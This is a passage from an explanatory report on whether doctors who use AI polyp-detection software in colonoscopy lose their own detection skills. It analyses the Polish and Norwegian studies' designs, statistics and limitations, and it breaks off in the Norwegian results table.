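# Does using AI weaken doctors' own diagnostic skills? The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies and the wider evidence

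## Colonoscopy, AI polyp detection and what losing a skill means

Colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Doctors use it to look for bowel cancer and to remove the benign growths from which it can develop. A growing number use computer-aided detection (CADe), AI software that marks possible growths on the live image. In most randomized trials, doctors find more growths while the software is running. It is less clear how getting used to the software affects their ability to find growths without it.

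Two recent studies reached different results. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported that experienced doctors at four Polish centres, working without AI, found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI detection software and in 22.4% after it had come into regular use. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of using computer-aided detection and found no significant change in what they detected without it.

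In November 2026 the general press was still discussing the concern that AI weakens doctors' skills, but some articles left out one or both colonoscopy studies. *Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens* (Christensen, 2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., gave the Polish figures and a warning from Denmark's ethics council but left out the Norwegian trial. It opens by saying that doctors overlooked cancer after AI arrived. This overstates the finding, because Budzyń and colleagues counted precancerous growths and did not measure missed cancers. Later in the article, Christensen describes the result correctly and adds that AI may not be the cause. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), in Newsweek, covered a debate among American health leaders and mentioned neither study. In July, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) had reported that evidence suggested people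 in medicine and other fields were starting to lose skills.

### The examination and the adenoma detection rate

Before a colonoscopy, the patient drinks a laxative solution to empty the bowel, because stool blocks the camera's view. The endoscopist (the doctor or other clinician who carries out the examination) pushes the tube to the caecum, the pouch at the far end of the large bowel, then draws it slowly back, doing most of the searching on the way out. In the Norwegian trial, this withdrawal took a median of 9 minutes for experienced endoscopists and 10 minutes for inexperienced ones.

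Endoscopists look for polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining. Many polyps are adenomas, which are benign but can develop into cancer. Others are harmless, and only a laboratory examination of the tissue can confirm which type a polyp is. In a trial at four Danish hospitals, reported in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Bräuner, Bielik and colleagues, 2025), endoscopists sent 1,404 polyps to the laboratory, and about 70% proved to be adenomas or closely related precancerous growths.

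Endoscopists remove adenomas so that they cannot turn into cancer. Most would never become dangerous, but nobody can reliably predict which ones will. Doctors classify adenomas as advanced if they are large or have other features linked to a higher risk. Endoscopists still remove nearly every polyp they find, usually on the spot, with small forceps or a wire loop. The Danish endoscopists left only some small polyps that they judged harmless.

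The usual measure of how well an endoscopist searches is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Suppose an endoscopist examines 20 patients and finds no adenomas in 15 of them, one each in four, and four in the last. That makes eight adenomas, but the ADR is 5 out of 20, or 25%, because each patient counts once. If the endoscopist had missed three of the four adenomas in the last patient, the ADR would still be 25%, but missing the only adenoma in one of the other patients would have lowered it to 20%. Researchers therefore often report the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy as well.

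Endoscopists with a higher ADR have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, which is why hospitals and researchers care about it. But ADR measures skill only indirectly, because it counts what the endoscopist found and nobody knows how many adenomas were there to find. It also depends heavily on who the patients are. Without AI, the Danish endoscopists had an ADR of 46.6% across all patients but 58.1% among those who came for screening after a positive stool test. A Polish rate of 28.4% therefore does not show that Polish endoscopists search less well than Danish ones.

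The counting rules also differ. Budzyń and colleagues left out sessile serrated lesions, flatter growths that can also lead to cancer, while Bräuner and colleagues included those that already contained abnormal cells. A change in ADR is evidence about skill only if the patients and the counting rules stay much the same.

### What the software does and what the doctor still does

CADe software analyses the camera video during the examination. In the Danish trial, endoscopists switched it on when they reached the caecum. In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues advised endoscopists to do the same, though two kept it on from the start. As the endoscopist draws the tube back, the software looks for anything that resembles the polyps in its training data. It draws a box on the screen around each possible polyp, and some systems also make a sound.

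The endoscopist then has to decide whether the box surrounds a polyp or a false alarm, such as a fold or a bubble. The endoscopist either removes a polyp or leaves it, and the laboratory later identifies the ones removed. Some products also label the type of polyp. The system in the Danish trial displayed "adenoma", "non-adenoma" or "no prediction" next to the mark. The Norwegian endoscopists worked without this function.

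The endoscopist still does much of the work. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so an adenoma behind a fold or under leftover stool goes unmarked. The endoscopist has to wash the bowel wall, open out the folds and withdraw slowly enough for the whole lining to pass in front of the lens. They also have to keep looking, because the software misses some polyps in plain view. CADe takes over only part of one task, noticing polyps that are already on the screen. If the software does weaken a skill, visual search is the most obvious candidate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect a broader effect, in which people who rely on such support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

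The software tends to help while it is on. In the Danish trial, the ADR was 59.1% with CADe and 46.6% without it, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials with an average gain of 8.1 points. Most of the additional polyps found are tiny. The Danish endoscopists removed 623 polyps of 5 millimetres or less with CADe and 478 without it, but they removed 75 polyps of 10 millimetres or more with CADe and 71 without it.

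Some of the extra removals do not benefit the patient. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a July 2026 review, reports that endoscopists using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, a common harmless type. In the Danish data, the number of non-adenomas per examination rose from 0.47 to 0.58, but the share of patients who had only harmless tissue removed did not go up.

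### Deskilling, never-skilling and automation bias

Deskilling is the loss of an existing skill through use of a tool. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an erosion of technical and diagnostic skills through over-reliance on automated systems. For example, an endoscopist might find adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients before using CADe, then, after a year of using it, find them in only 25 of 100 similar patients when the software is unavailable.

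Never-skilling affects people who have not yet learned the skill. A trainee who does the first 500 colonoscopies with CADe switched on may never learn to search the whole screen, because the box always showed them where to look. Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from October, relayed a warning about this from an article in the medical journal JAMA. Never-skilling needs a different test from deskilling because the trainee has no earlier performance to compare against. Researchers have to compare trainees who learned with the tool to trainees who learned without it.

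Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, even when it is wrong. An endoscopist shows this bias by moving on from a faint, flat patch on the bowel wall because the software drew no box around it, or by removing healthy tissue because the software did draw one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) found that doctors read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. Such errors occur while the tool is in use and do not require any lasting loss of ability. The endoscopist who passed over the flat patch might well have stopped to examine it without the software. Years of deferring to the software could cause deskilling, but that claim needs separate evidence.

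At the debate that Tanner covered, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in the United States, questioned whether losing a skill matters if the tool is always there. He had once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic methods would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. The comparison only partly applies to colonoscopy, because the software can be absent or out of order, and even when it works, only the endoscopist can spot the polyps it misses.

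### Why the AI has to be off

A detection rate measured with CADe running reflects the combined performance of the doctor and the software. Suppose an endoscopist's ADR is 30% alone and 38% with CADe, and after a year of regular use it is 25% alone and 37% with CADe. A hospital that recorded only routine practice would see a rise from 30% before CADe to 37% with it, and would miss the drop of five percentage points in the endoscopist's unaided rate. Because the software can compensate for a loss of skill, a higher ADR with the AI on is compatible with deskilling, no change or improvement in the doctor's own skill.

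Testing whether endoscopists have lost skill requires measuring their detection rate in unassisted colonoscopy (with the AI off or absent) both before and after a period of AI exposure. An unassisted rate of 25% means little without an earlier one to compare it with. The endoscopists must also use CADe regularly enough between the two measurements for their habits to change.

Hospitals in the Danish trial alternated two weeks with CADe and two weeks without, which is a sensible way to measure the software's immediate effect. But the 46.6% figure without CADe comes from endoscopists who were using it every other fortnight, and the trial has no comparable figure from before they started. If their unassisted skill had declined in the meantime, the 46.6% would be too low and the 12.5-point gain would overstate the software's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for randomized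 trials of CADe in general, and the Danish results can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

### Comparisons and confidence intervals

The Polish result comes from a before-and-after comparison, in which researchers compare results from a period before some change with results from a period after it. The method is cheap, can use existing records, and lets researchers compare the same doctors with themselves. Its weakness is that other things may have changed at the same time. If the patients in the second period were younger, the ADR would fall even if the endoscopists searched just as well as before. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged caution about the Polish study for this reason. Sánchez classes single before-and-after studies as signals, which can suggest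 a hypothesis but cannot establish it. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that the researchers recorded.

In a randomized trial, each patient is assigned by chance to colonoscopy with or without CADe, so the two groups differ in age, sex and every other characteristic only by luck, and in large groups these differences mostly even out. The Danish trial came close to this by assigning patients according to the calendar, which is why Bräuner and colleagues call it quasi-randomized. Some imbalance remained, as doctors had referred 17.0% of the patients in the CADe group for suspected cancer, against 27.3% in the other group.

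Assigning patients at random shows how CADe affects a patient's examination. To test for deskilling, researchers would have to assign endoscopists at random. Half would work with CADe for some months, half would work without it, and then all of them would do colonoscopies with the AI off. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study did this. Pedersen and colleagues call their study a trial and planned it in advance, but all 13 endoscopists went through the same periods in the same order, so on this question it too compares before with after. A randomized version would also need many endoscopists, because with only a dozen or so, those who are better at finding polyps could easily end up in one group by chance.

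Even a perfectly fair comparison gives a somewhat different answer each time, because different patients happen to come through the door. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with their data. More exactly, if they repeated the study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. For a detection rate *p* from *n* colonoscopies, the interval is roughly

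*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 50 of 200 patients has an ADR of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 31%. With 500 out of 2,000, the ADR is the same but the interval narrows to about 23% to 27%. The interval for a difference between two rates is wider than for either rate alone, because both rates are uncertain. For the Polish fall of 6.0 points, it runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the data are compatible with a small or a large fall but hard to reconcile with no fall at all.

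Researchers call a difference not statistically significant when its confidence interval includes zero, but this doesn't show that nothing changed. An interval from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 3, for example, includes zero but also includes losses large enough to matter to patients. The interval also accounts only for chance. If the patients in the second period were easier or harder cases, the whole interval would be shifted, and a larger study of the same kind would narrow it without correcting the shift.

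## The Polish study: detection before and after AI arrived

The four Polish centres that Budzyń and colleagues studied were taking part in ACCEPT (Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention), a randomized trial testing whether using CADe in screening programmes prevents bowel cancer and deaths from it. The University of Oslo puts the planned size at about 220,000 people in Europe and Japan, the first of whom joined in Radom, Poland, in November 2021. The researchers will first compare detection of adenomas and advanced adenomas, then cancer cases and deaths after a long follow-up. CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*, a progress report on the project, describes the Polish phase as a pilot to check that such a large trial was feasible.

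In the ACCEPT trial, whether a patient gets AI depends on the date of the examination, because the software comes on automatically on some days and stays off on others. The trial covers people who come for screening, but doctors use the same machines for patients who come for other reasons, such as bleeding or a change in bowel habits. Budzyń and colleagues analysed the records of these diagnostic patients, who also got AI or not according to the date.

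After AI arrived, the doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others, so the researchers could observe the unassisted work of doctors who used AI regularly. Assignment by date also allows a fair comparison between AI and non-AI examinations in the same months. But the comparison relevant to deskilling is between the months before and after AI arrived, and assignment by date does not make that comparison fairer.

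The centres introduced the software, Olympus's ENDO-AID, between 25 November and 14 December 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after it, from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the software. They also excluded patients with inflammatory bowel disease, earlier bowel surgery or a growth that doctors already knew about. The 19 endoscopists (16 physicians and three surgeons) had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average, and all of them worked in both periods. They did 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, 648 without AI and 734 with it.

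### The fall in detection

Before AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, so the fall amounts to some 39 people. (The count includes the few patients who had a cancer.)

The confidence interval can be worked out from these numbers. For a difference between two rates, the formula for a single rate gains a second term under the square root:

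(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ is 0.2843, *n*₁ is 795, *p*₂ is 0.2238 and *n*₂ is 648. The difference is −0.0605 and the square root is 0.0229. The resulting interval, −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points, matches the published one.

A fall of 6 percentage points is about a fifth of the starting rate, which is why headlines said doctors had become 20% worse. Rogelberg's (2025) Fortune article, *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, mistakenly gives 28.4% as the detection rate with AI, when it was the rate before the doctors had AI. The mistake matters because a drop after switching off a helpful tool would show only that the tool helps.

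Budzyń and colleagues then adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients. They tested these characteristics one at a time: the patient's age, sex and reason for referral, sedation, bowel cleanliness, the centre, and the endoscopist's sex, specialty and experience. They kept only those with a statistically significant link to finding an adenoma, which were the patient's sex, whether the patient was 60 or older, and whether the patient had alarm symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss. The final model adjusted for these three characteristics and for some endoscopists finding more adenomas than others.

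The model gave an odds ratio of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The odds are the number of patients with an adenoma divided by the number without one. Before AI, they were 226/569, or 0.40. Multiplying by 0.69 gives 0.27, which corresponds to an ADR of about 21.5%, so adjustment made the fall slightly larger.

Detection fell at every centre, but very unevenly.

| Unassisted colonoscopies | Before AI | After AI | Change in points (95% CI) |
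|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 58/197 (29.4%) | 33/157 (21.0%) | −8.4 (−17.4 to 0.6) |
| Centre 2 | 43/198 (21.7%) | 23/110 (20.9%) | −0.8 (−10.3 to 8.7) |
| Centre 3 | 79/199 (39.7%) | 53/192 (27.6%) | −12.1 (−21.4 to −2.8) |
| Centre 4 | 46/201 (22.9%) | 36/189 (19.0%) | −3.8 (−11.9 to 4.2) |
| Physicians | 199/671 (29.7%) | 135/574 (23.5%) | −6.1 (−11.0 to −1.2) |
| Surgeons | 27/124 (21.8%) | 10/74 (13.5%) | −8.3 (−18.9 to 2.4) |
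| Male endoscopists (14) | 148/587 (25.2%) | 106/474 (22.4%) | −2.9 (−8.0 to 2.3) |
| Female endoscopists (5) | 78/208 (37.5%) | 39/174 (22.4%) | −15.1 (−24.1 to −6.0) |

Two of these intervals differ from the printed ones because the paper gives their upper limits the wrong sign. It prints 2.8 for Centre 3 and −2.4 for surgeons, but the counts show that these should be −2.8 and 2.4.

Much of the result comes from Centre 3. In the other three centres combined, the ADR fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a change of −4.5 points (interval −9.5 to 0.6). This shows how much the finding depends on one clinic, but it is not a better estimate, because leaving out the most extreme centre always shrinks an effect.

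Budzyń and colleagues offer two explanations for the larger falls at the centres that started higher. Centres with low detection rates may have had less room to get worse. Or the high starting rates may have been partly luck and would have dropped towards the average anyway, an effect known as regression to the mean. This could explain why Centre 3 fell further than Centre 2, but it is a poor explanation for the overall fall, because the four centres were not chosen for their high starting rates.

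The five female endoscopists started well above the men and ended at the same 22.4%, but the group is too small to read much into this contrast. Budzyń and colleagues call for more research on it. Among patients, detection fell in women of both age groups and in men under 60, but rose by 1.6 points in men of 60 and over. The printed interval for the older men, −9.8 to 3.0, is not centred on 1.6, so the upper limit should probably read 13.0.

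### Advanced adenomas and cancers

The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before AI to 0.063 after. But these averages correspond to only about 49 advanced adenomas in the first period and 41 in the second, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.03. The data are therefore compatible with a drop of nearly half or a similar rise.

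The endoscopists found cancer in 6 of the 795 patients before AI (0.8%) and in 8 of the 648 after it (1.2%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures don't support the claim in B.T. that doctors overlooked cancer after AI arrived. The researchers did not follow the patients for years after the examination, as they would have needed to do to count missed cancers. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Brunel University of London, made an error in the other direction in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, when he said the paper indicated that AI still spots more cancers overall. The paper's detection rate for AI-assisted examinations is for adenomas, not cancers.

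The average number of adenomas of any kind fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per colonoscopy, which was not statistically significant. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the average barely changed, from 1.91 to 1.92. If the doctors had missed a random fifth of all adenomas, this second average would probably have fallen slightly too, because some patients with three adenomas would have had only two found. The steady average fits slightly better with fewer patients having adenomas in the second period. But the confidence interval for the change, from −0.36 to 0.34, is too wide to tell which explanation is right.

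### Detection with the AI on

With AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. This was higher than their 22.4% without AI in the same months, but lower than their 28.4% before AI was introduced. Across all 1,382 examinations in the second period, the ADR was 24.0%, so overall detection fell by more than 4 points after the centres introduced a tool meant to raise it.

One explanation is that something other than the doctors' skill changed. For example, if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, the ADR would have fallen on both AI and non-AI days, with the software adding a few points on the days it was running. The data fit this pattern. The 3-point gap between AI and non-AI days is smaller than the average gain in randomized trials, and its interval, from −1.5 to 7.5, includes zero.

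Deskilling could also produce the pattern, but only in some forms. If the doctors had only become worse at noticing polyps on the screen, the software should have made up for much of the loss on AI days, and detection with AI should have been close to 28.4% or above it. A wider decline in care could lower detection even with AI, because a doctor who withdraws the tube faster or washes the bowel wall less thoroughly will show the camera fewer adenomas, and the software cannot make up for that. Budzyń and colleagues suspect a loss of motivation and focus, but they describe it as affecting decisions made without AI. It would have to carry over to AI days to explain the low figure on those days.

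A third possibility is that the difference was due to chance. When the researchers compared AI-assisted examinations with those before AI, adjusting for patient characteristics, the odds ratio was 0.80, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.02. Because the interval includes 1, detection with AI may have been no lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues instead take the same figures to mean that the control groups in earlier CADe trials may have performed below their normal level.

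### Patients, workload and season

Patients in the second period differed slightly from those in the first. Their median age was 59 instead of 62, 45.4% were men instead of 38.0%, and 81.9% had sedation instead of 77.1%. Budzyń and colleagues argue that more men and more sedation would normally raise the ADR, which makes the fall more striking. This is only partly convincing. Men did have more adenomas, but sedation made no detectable difference in the study's data, and the lower age would tend to reduce the ADR.

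Differences in patients' ages cannot explain much of the fall. The endoscopists found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60 and 35.6% of those aged 60 or over. For age alone to lower the ADR by 6 percentage points, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 points, far more than a three-year shift in the median age suggests. The model also adjusted for age group.

Unrecorded differences between the patients are a bigger worry. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for American gastroenterologists, thought some confounding probably remained after adjustment. The reason for the examination was unknown for 35.1% of patients before AI and 39.8% after it, so the model could do little to adjust for it. Zhou was also unsure whether all the unassisted patients in the second period had been randomized. The automatic switching by date partly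 resolves this, but it does not make those patients comparable with the patients of the previous autumn.

Another reason to think the patients changed is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the freed appointments to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, noted the resulting jump from 795 to 1,382 examinations and suggested that a heavier workload might have left the doctors more rushed or more tired.

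But the 795 and the 1,382 are counts of diagnostic examinations only, and Budzyń and colleagues do not report the total number of colonoscopies. If the extra diagnostic examinations replaced screening ones, the doctors may not have been working any harder than before. The suspension is more troubling because it may have changed who was being examined. People who had been on a waiting list may well have been less likely to have adenomas than those the centres had seen sooner. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the suspension as a possible confounder, but their adjustment corrects for it only as far as age, sex and alarm symptoms capture the difference between the patients.

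The first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. Sánchez lists seasonal variation and trends over time among the explanations that the study cannot exclude. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they chose a short window to limit such trends. A short window helps limit the effect of slow changes, such as new equipment or ageing staff, but not the effect of season, because the three months before early December and the three months after it fall in different seasons.

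A comparison centre without AI would have helped with all of these problems, but the study had none. If a similar centre had gone through the same winter and suspension of screening, and its ADR had stayed at its autumn level, deskilling would be a much stronger explanation. If its ADR had also fallen by 6 points, AI would not be needed to explain the drop in the study. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the paper, Budzyń and colleagues said that future trials should pay careful attention to control conditions and the effects of time.

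### Few endoscopists, and no blinding

On average, each endoscopist did about 42 unassisted colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 34 after. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, told GI & Hepatology News that his own ADR might vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. For a single doctor, that figure is if anything too low, because with 42 and 34 examinations, chance alone could move the rate by almost 20 percentage points in either direction. Most endoscopists in the study had a lower ADR after AI and only four had a higher one, but these individual changes mean little, and Budzyń and colleagues advise caution in interpreting them.

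Bhuta's objection is weaker for the overall fall, which is based on 1,443 examinations, but it still applies. The interval from −10.5 to −1.6 treats each colonoscopy as independent. The adjusted model allows for some doctors being better at finding adenomas than others, but not for some reacting more strongly to AI than others. If reactions vary as widely as the figures for centres and for male and female doctors suggest, the published interval understates the uncertainty about endoscopists in general.

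The endoscopists also knew whether the AI was on, because its boxes appeared on the screen. A doctor who considers the software an improvement might make less effort on days without it, even with no loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues respond that blinding was impossible and that they were studying behaviour in any case, but they accept that the lack of blinding may have biased the results. The doctors were probably not influenced by an expectation of deskilling, however. Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025), a story from the American broadcaster NPR, reports that the clinics had been collecting data on whether the AI worked, and that the researchers noticed the fall in detection when they reanalysed the data.

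Romańczyk and his colleagues had not expected the result, so they had collected no data that could explain it. The most useful missing figure is withdrawal time, which Zhou also singles out. If the doctors had spent less time searching after AI arrived, that would have pointed to a change in their behaviour, whereas if the time had stayed the same, a change in the patients would seem more likely.

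Zhou also doubts how far the result applies elsewhere. The ADR across all the unassisted colonoscopies was 25.7%, whereas American endoscopists now have a target of 35%. Within the study, however, ADR fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which gives no reason to expect endoscopists with higher detection rates to be unaffected. Those larger falls may be due to regression to the mean.

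### Lost skill or changed habit

Johan Hulleman, a Manchester University researcher who studies how people rely on AI, told NPR, in the article on the Michigan Public site, that three months seemed a very short time to lose a skill built up over 26 years. He thought differences between the patients might explain the fall, and added that nobody knows how many polyps there really were. Osmani made a similar point about the three months, but suggested the doctors might have changed their habits rather than lost a skill.

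To rule out ordinary drift in the doctors' performance, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced people were unlikely to change much over a short period. Hulleman uses almost the same argument against deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues can reject drift on these grounds and still blame AI only if three months of using AI can change doctors' performance in a way that ordinary practice does not. This is easier to believe of attention than of knowledge, because an endoscopist can stop scanning the edges of the screen within weeks but would hardly forget what an adenoma looks like.

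Romańczyk's own explanations include both ideas. In Awesome Capital's *Relying on AI in Colonoscopies May Erode Clinicians' Skills* (2025), a repost of a MedPage Today article, he describes a "Google Maps effect", in which people used to satellite navigation struggle with an ordinary map. He told NPR that doctors subconsciously wait for the software's green box and so pay less attention. The first explanation implies that doctors lose ability through lack of practice, but a doctor who is waiting for the box may still have the ability and might recover quickly once AI was removed for good. The study could not test this because it had no later period without AI. As Pedersen and colleagues observe, the Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations while still using AI on other days.

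Omer Ahmad of University College London wrote a comment that the journal published alongside the paper. He suggested that the fall could reflect weaker habits of visual search, changed patterns of gaze, duller pattern recognition and less confidence in diagnosis. He warned of a "quiet erosion of fundamental skills" and wanted doctors to do some of their routine work without AI. He was more tentative about the cause when he spoke to MedPage Today. He said there was no quick way to identify it and that doing so would take high-quality studies, perhaps with a crossover design, in which each doctor works for a time with AI and for a time without. Such studies would need to record how doctors behave as well as what they find.

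In one of the letters that followed, Davy van de Sande and colleagues argued that deskilling was an incomplete explanation of the result. They wrote that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. An endoscopist with AI might watch each frame less closely but take more care to expose the whole bowel lining and to judge which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is a reasonable description of a good division of labour, but the Polish data show little sign of one. If the doctors had been exposing more of the lining while the software watched the screen, detection on AI days should have risen above its earlier level, but it was only 25.3%.

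Two other letters covered matters the study left out. Kyle Lam raised the issue of less experienced endoscopists, none of whom took part. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, of Sheba Medical Center in Israel, pointed to sessile serrated lesions, which the study's ADR did not count. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agreed that any loss of skill might be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, but said this too needed testing in trials.

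They also called their study "hypothesis-generating" and said that the field now needed to determine whether the effect was genuine. Budzyń and Romańczyk had been less cautious when the paper came out. They told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that a fall across several centres and among most endoscopists pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". The later wording suits the evidence better. In 2026, their co-author Yuichi Mori still said in Lenharo's article that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

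## The Norwegian study: a prospective trial of learning and skill loss

Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work while those doctors were still using AI on other days. In Bergen, Norway, Pedersen and colleagues instead took the software away altogether and then looked at what doctors found without it. Their paper came out in June 2026. It seems to be the only Norwegian study to have tested whether AI weakens doctors' skills, so reports of a Norwegian trial that found no harm to doctors' independent skills almost certainly refer to it.

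### Three phases at three clinics

The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 at a university hospital (Haukeland), a local hospital (Haraldsplass) and a busy outpatient practice (Kanalspesialistene). Twelve physicians and one surgeon took part. Pedersen and colleagues classed six of them as experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven as inexperienced. The inexperienced group had each done between 100 and 1,000, so even they were past the very beginning of training.

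Each endoscopist worked first without CADe, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Patients had a CADe examination if their endoscopist was in the middle phase, rather than by random assignment, and the endoscopists knew which phase they were in. The system was Medtronic's GI Genius, a different product from the one used in the Polish study.

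Pedersen and colleagues analysed 5,013 outpatient colonoscopies, after leaving out 21 because of missing data or because the same patient appeared twice. The median age was 59, and 54% of the patients were women. About 60% had symptoms, 13% had inflammatory bowel disease and 12% came for a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer. The researchers excluded people referred by the national screening programme after a positive stool test. Adenomas are much more common in screening patients, and not all three clinics examined them.

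The phases were long, particularly for the inexperienced group. Their first-phase colonoscopies took place an average of 6.8 months after they joined the trial, their colonoscopies with CADe at 17.7 months, and their final-phase colonoscopies at 23.8 months. For the experienced endoscopists, the averages were 2.2, 7.6 and 11.8 months.

### A trial designed to look for learning

Researchers register trials publicly so that readers can check the results against the original plan. According to Syfrah (2022), a website that copies entries from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, the Norwegian trial started on 19 November 2021 and the researchers submitted their registration on 4 April 2022. They registered it more than four months late, although most of the final-phase examinations had not yet taken place.

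The April 2022 version of the entry, preserved in trials.co's *Improving Polyp Detection Rate by Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2022), lists two main outcomes: the polyp detection rate with and without AI, and whether that rate improves after the use of AI, which the researchers call a "learning effect". The entry does not mention deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues expected CADe to raise detection in both groups and the gain to last after they removed CADe.

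The trial can still test for deskilling, because the same comparison can show a fall as well as a rise, and the researchers used two-sided statistical tests, which allow for both. But they had no reason to decide beforehand how large a fall would matter, and they did not do so.

The researchers assumed that endoscopists would find polyps in 30% of patients without CADe and 35% with it, and they wanted an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power). They calculated that this required 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group, or 4,128 in all. After other studies found no significant benefit from CADe, they raised the target to 5,000, which they estimated would give 87% power.

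Those figures are right only for the two groups combined. The standard formula for the number of examinations needed in each phase is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.30 and *p*₂ = 0.35, it gives about 1,370, which is twice 688. The main outcomes were the changes within each group, but a single group with 688 colonoscopies per phase would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a real 5-point change. The experienced group did more than 1,000 colonoscopies per phase, enough for roughly a 75% chance of detecting a 5-point fall after CADe. The inexperienced group did only 476 in the final phase, so its chance was below 50%.

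### Counting polyps of 5 millimetres or more

Pedersen and colleagues used the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, known as PDR-5, and did not report the ADR. Norway's national colonoscopy register, Gastronet, already collects the PDR-5, which requires no laboratory result. The endoscopist estimates a polyp's size by comparing it with the forceps or wire loop.

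PDR-5 and the ADR overlap, but a harmless 6-millimetre polyp counts only towards PDR-5, and a 3-millimetre adenoma counts only towards the ADR. PDR-5 also includes sessile serrated lesions, which the Polish study left out. Nobody has established a reliable way to convert one rate into the other. Pedersen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which the ADR was about 0.68 times the detection rate for polyps of any size. They think the ratio of the ADR to PDR-5 may be closer to 1.

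The size limit means the trial could miss some deskilling. Most of the extra polyps that endoscopists find with CADe are tiny, as the Danish trial showed. If doctors who got used to the software mainly stopped noticing polyps of 2 or 3 millimetres, PDR-5 would hardly change. Pedersen and colleagues rightly reply that larger polyps matter more to patients. A steady PDR-5 is therefore fairly reassuring about the more dangerous polyps, but it is weak evidence that visual search as a whole has stayed the same.

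Endoscopists judge polyp size by eye, and one who records 4-millimetre polyps as 5 millimetres will have a higher PDR-5 without finding more polyps. The inexperienced endoscopists had a higher rate than the experienced ones in all three phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the inexperienced group may have overestimated sizes or inspected the bowel more carefully. If their size estimates became more accurate with practice, their PDR-5 could fall without any loss of skill.

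Pedersen and colleagues do not report the number of polyps per examination, and PDR-5, like the ADR, would not show whether an endoscopist who found one qualifying polyp missed others in the same patient. Both groups had longer withdrawal times when CADe was on, but the usable times come only from examinations in which the endoscopist took no tissue, and Pedersen and colleagues advise caution in interpreting them.

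### Detection in each phase

The table shows the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The 95% confidence intervals come from the formula for a single rate.

| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 216/678, 31.9% (28.4 to 35.4) | 257/651, 39.5% (35.7 to 43.2) | 173/476, 36.3% (32.0 to 40.7) |
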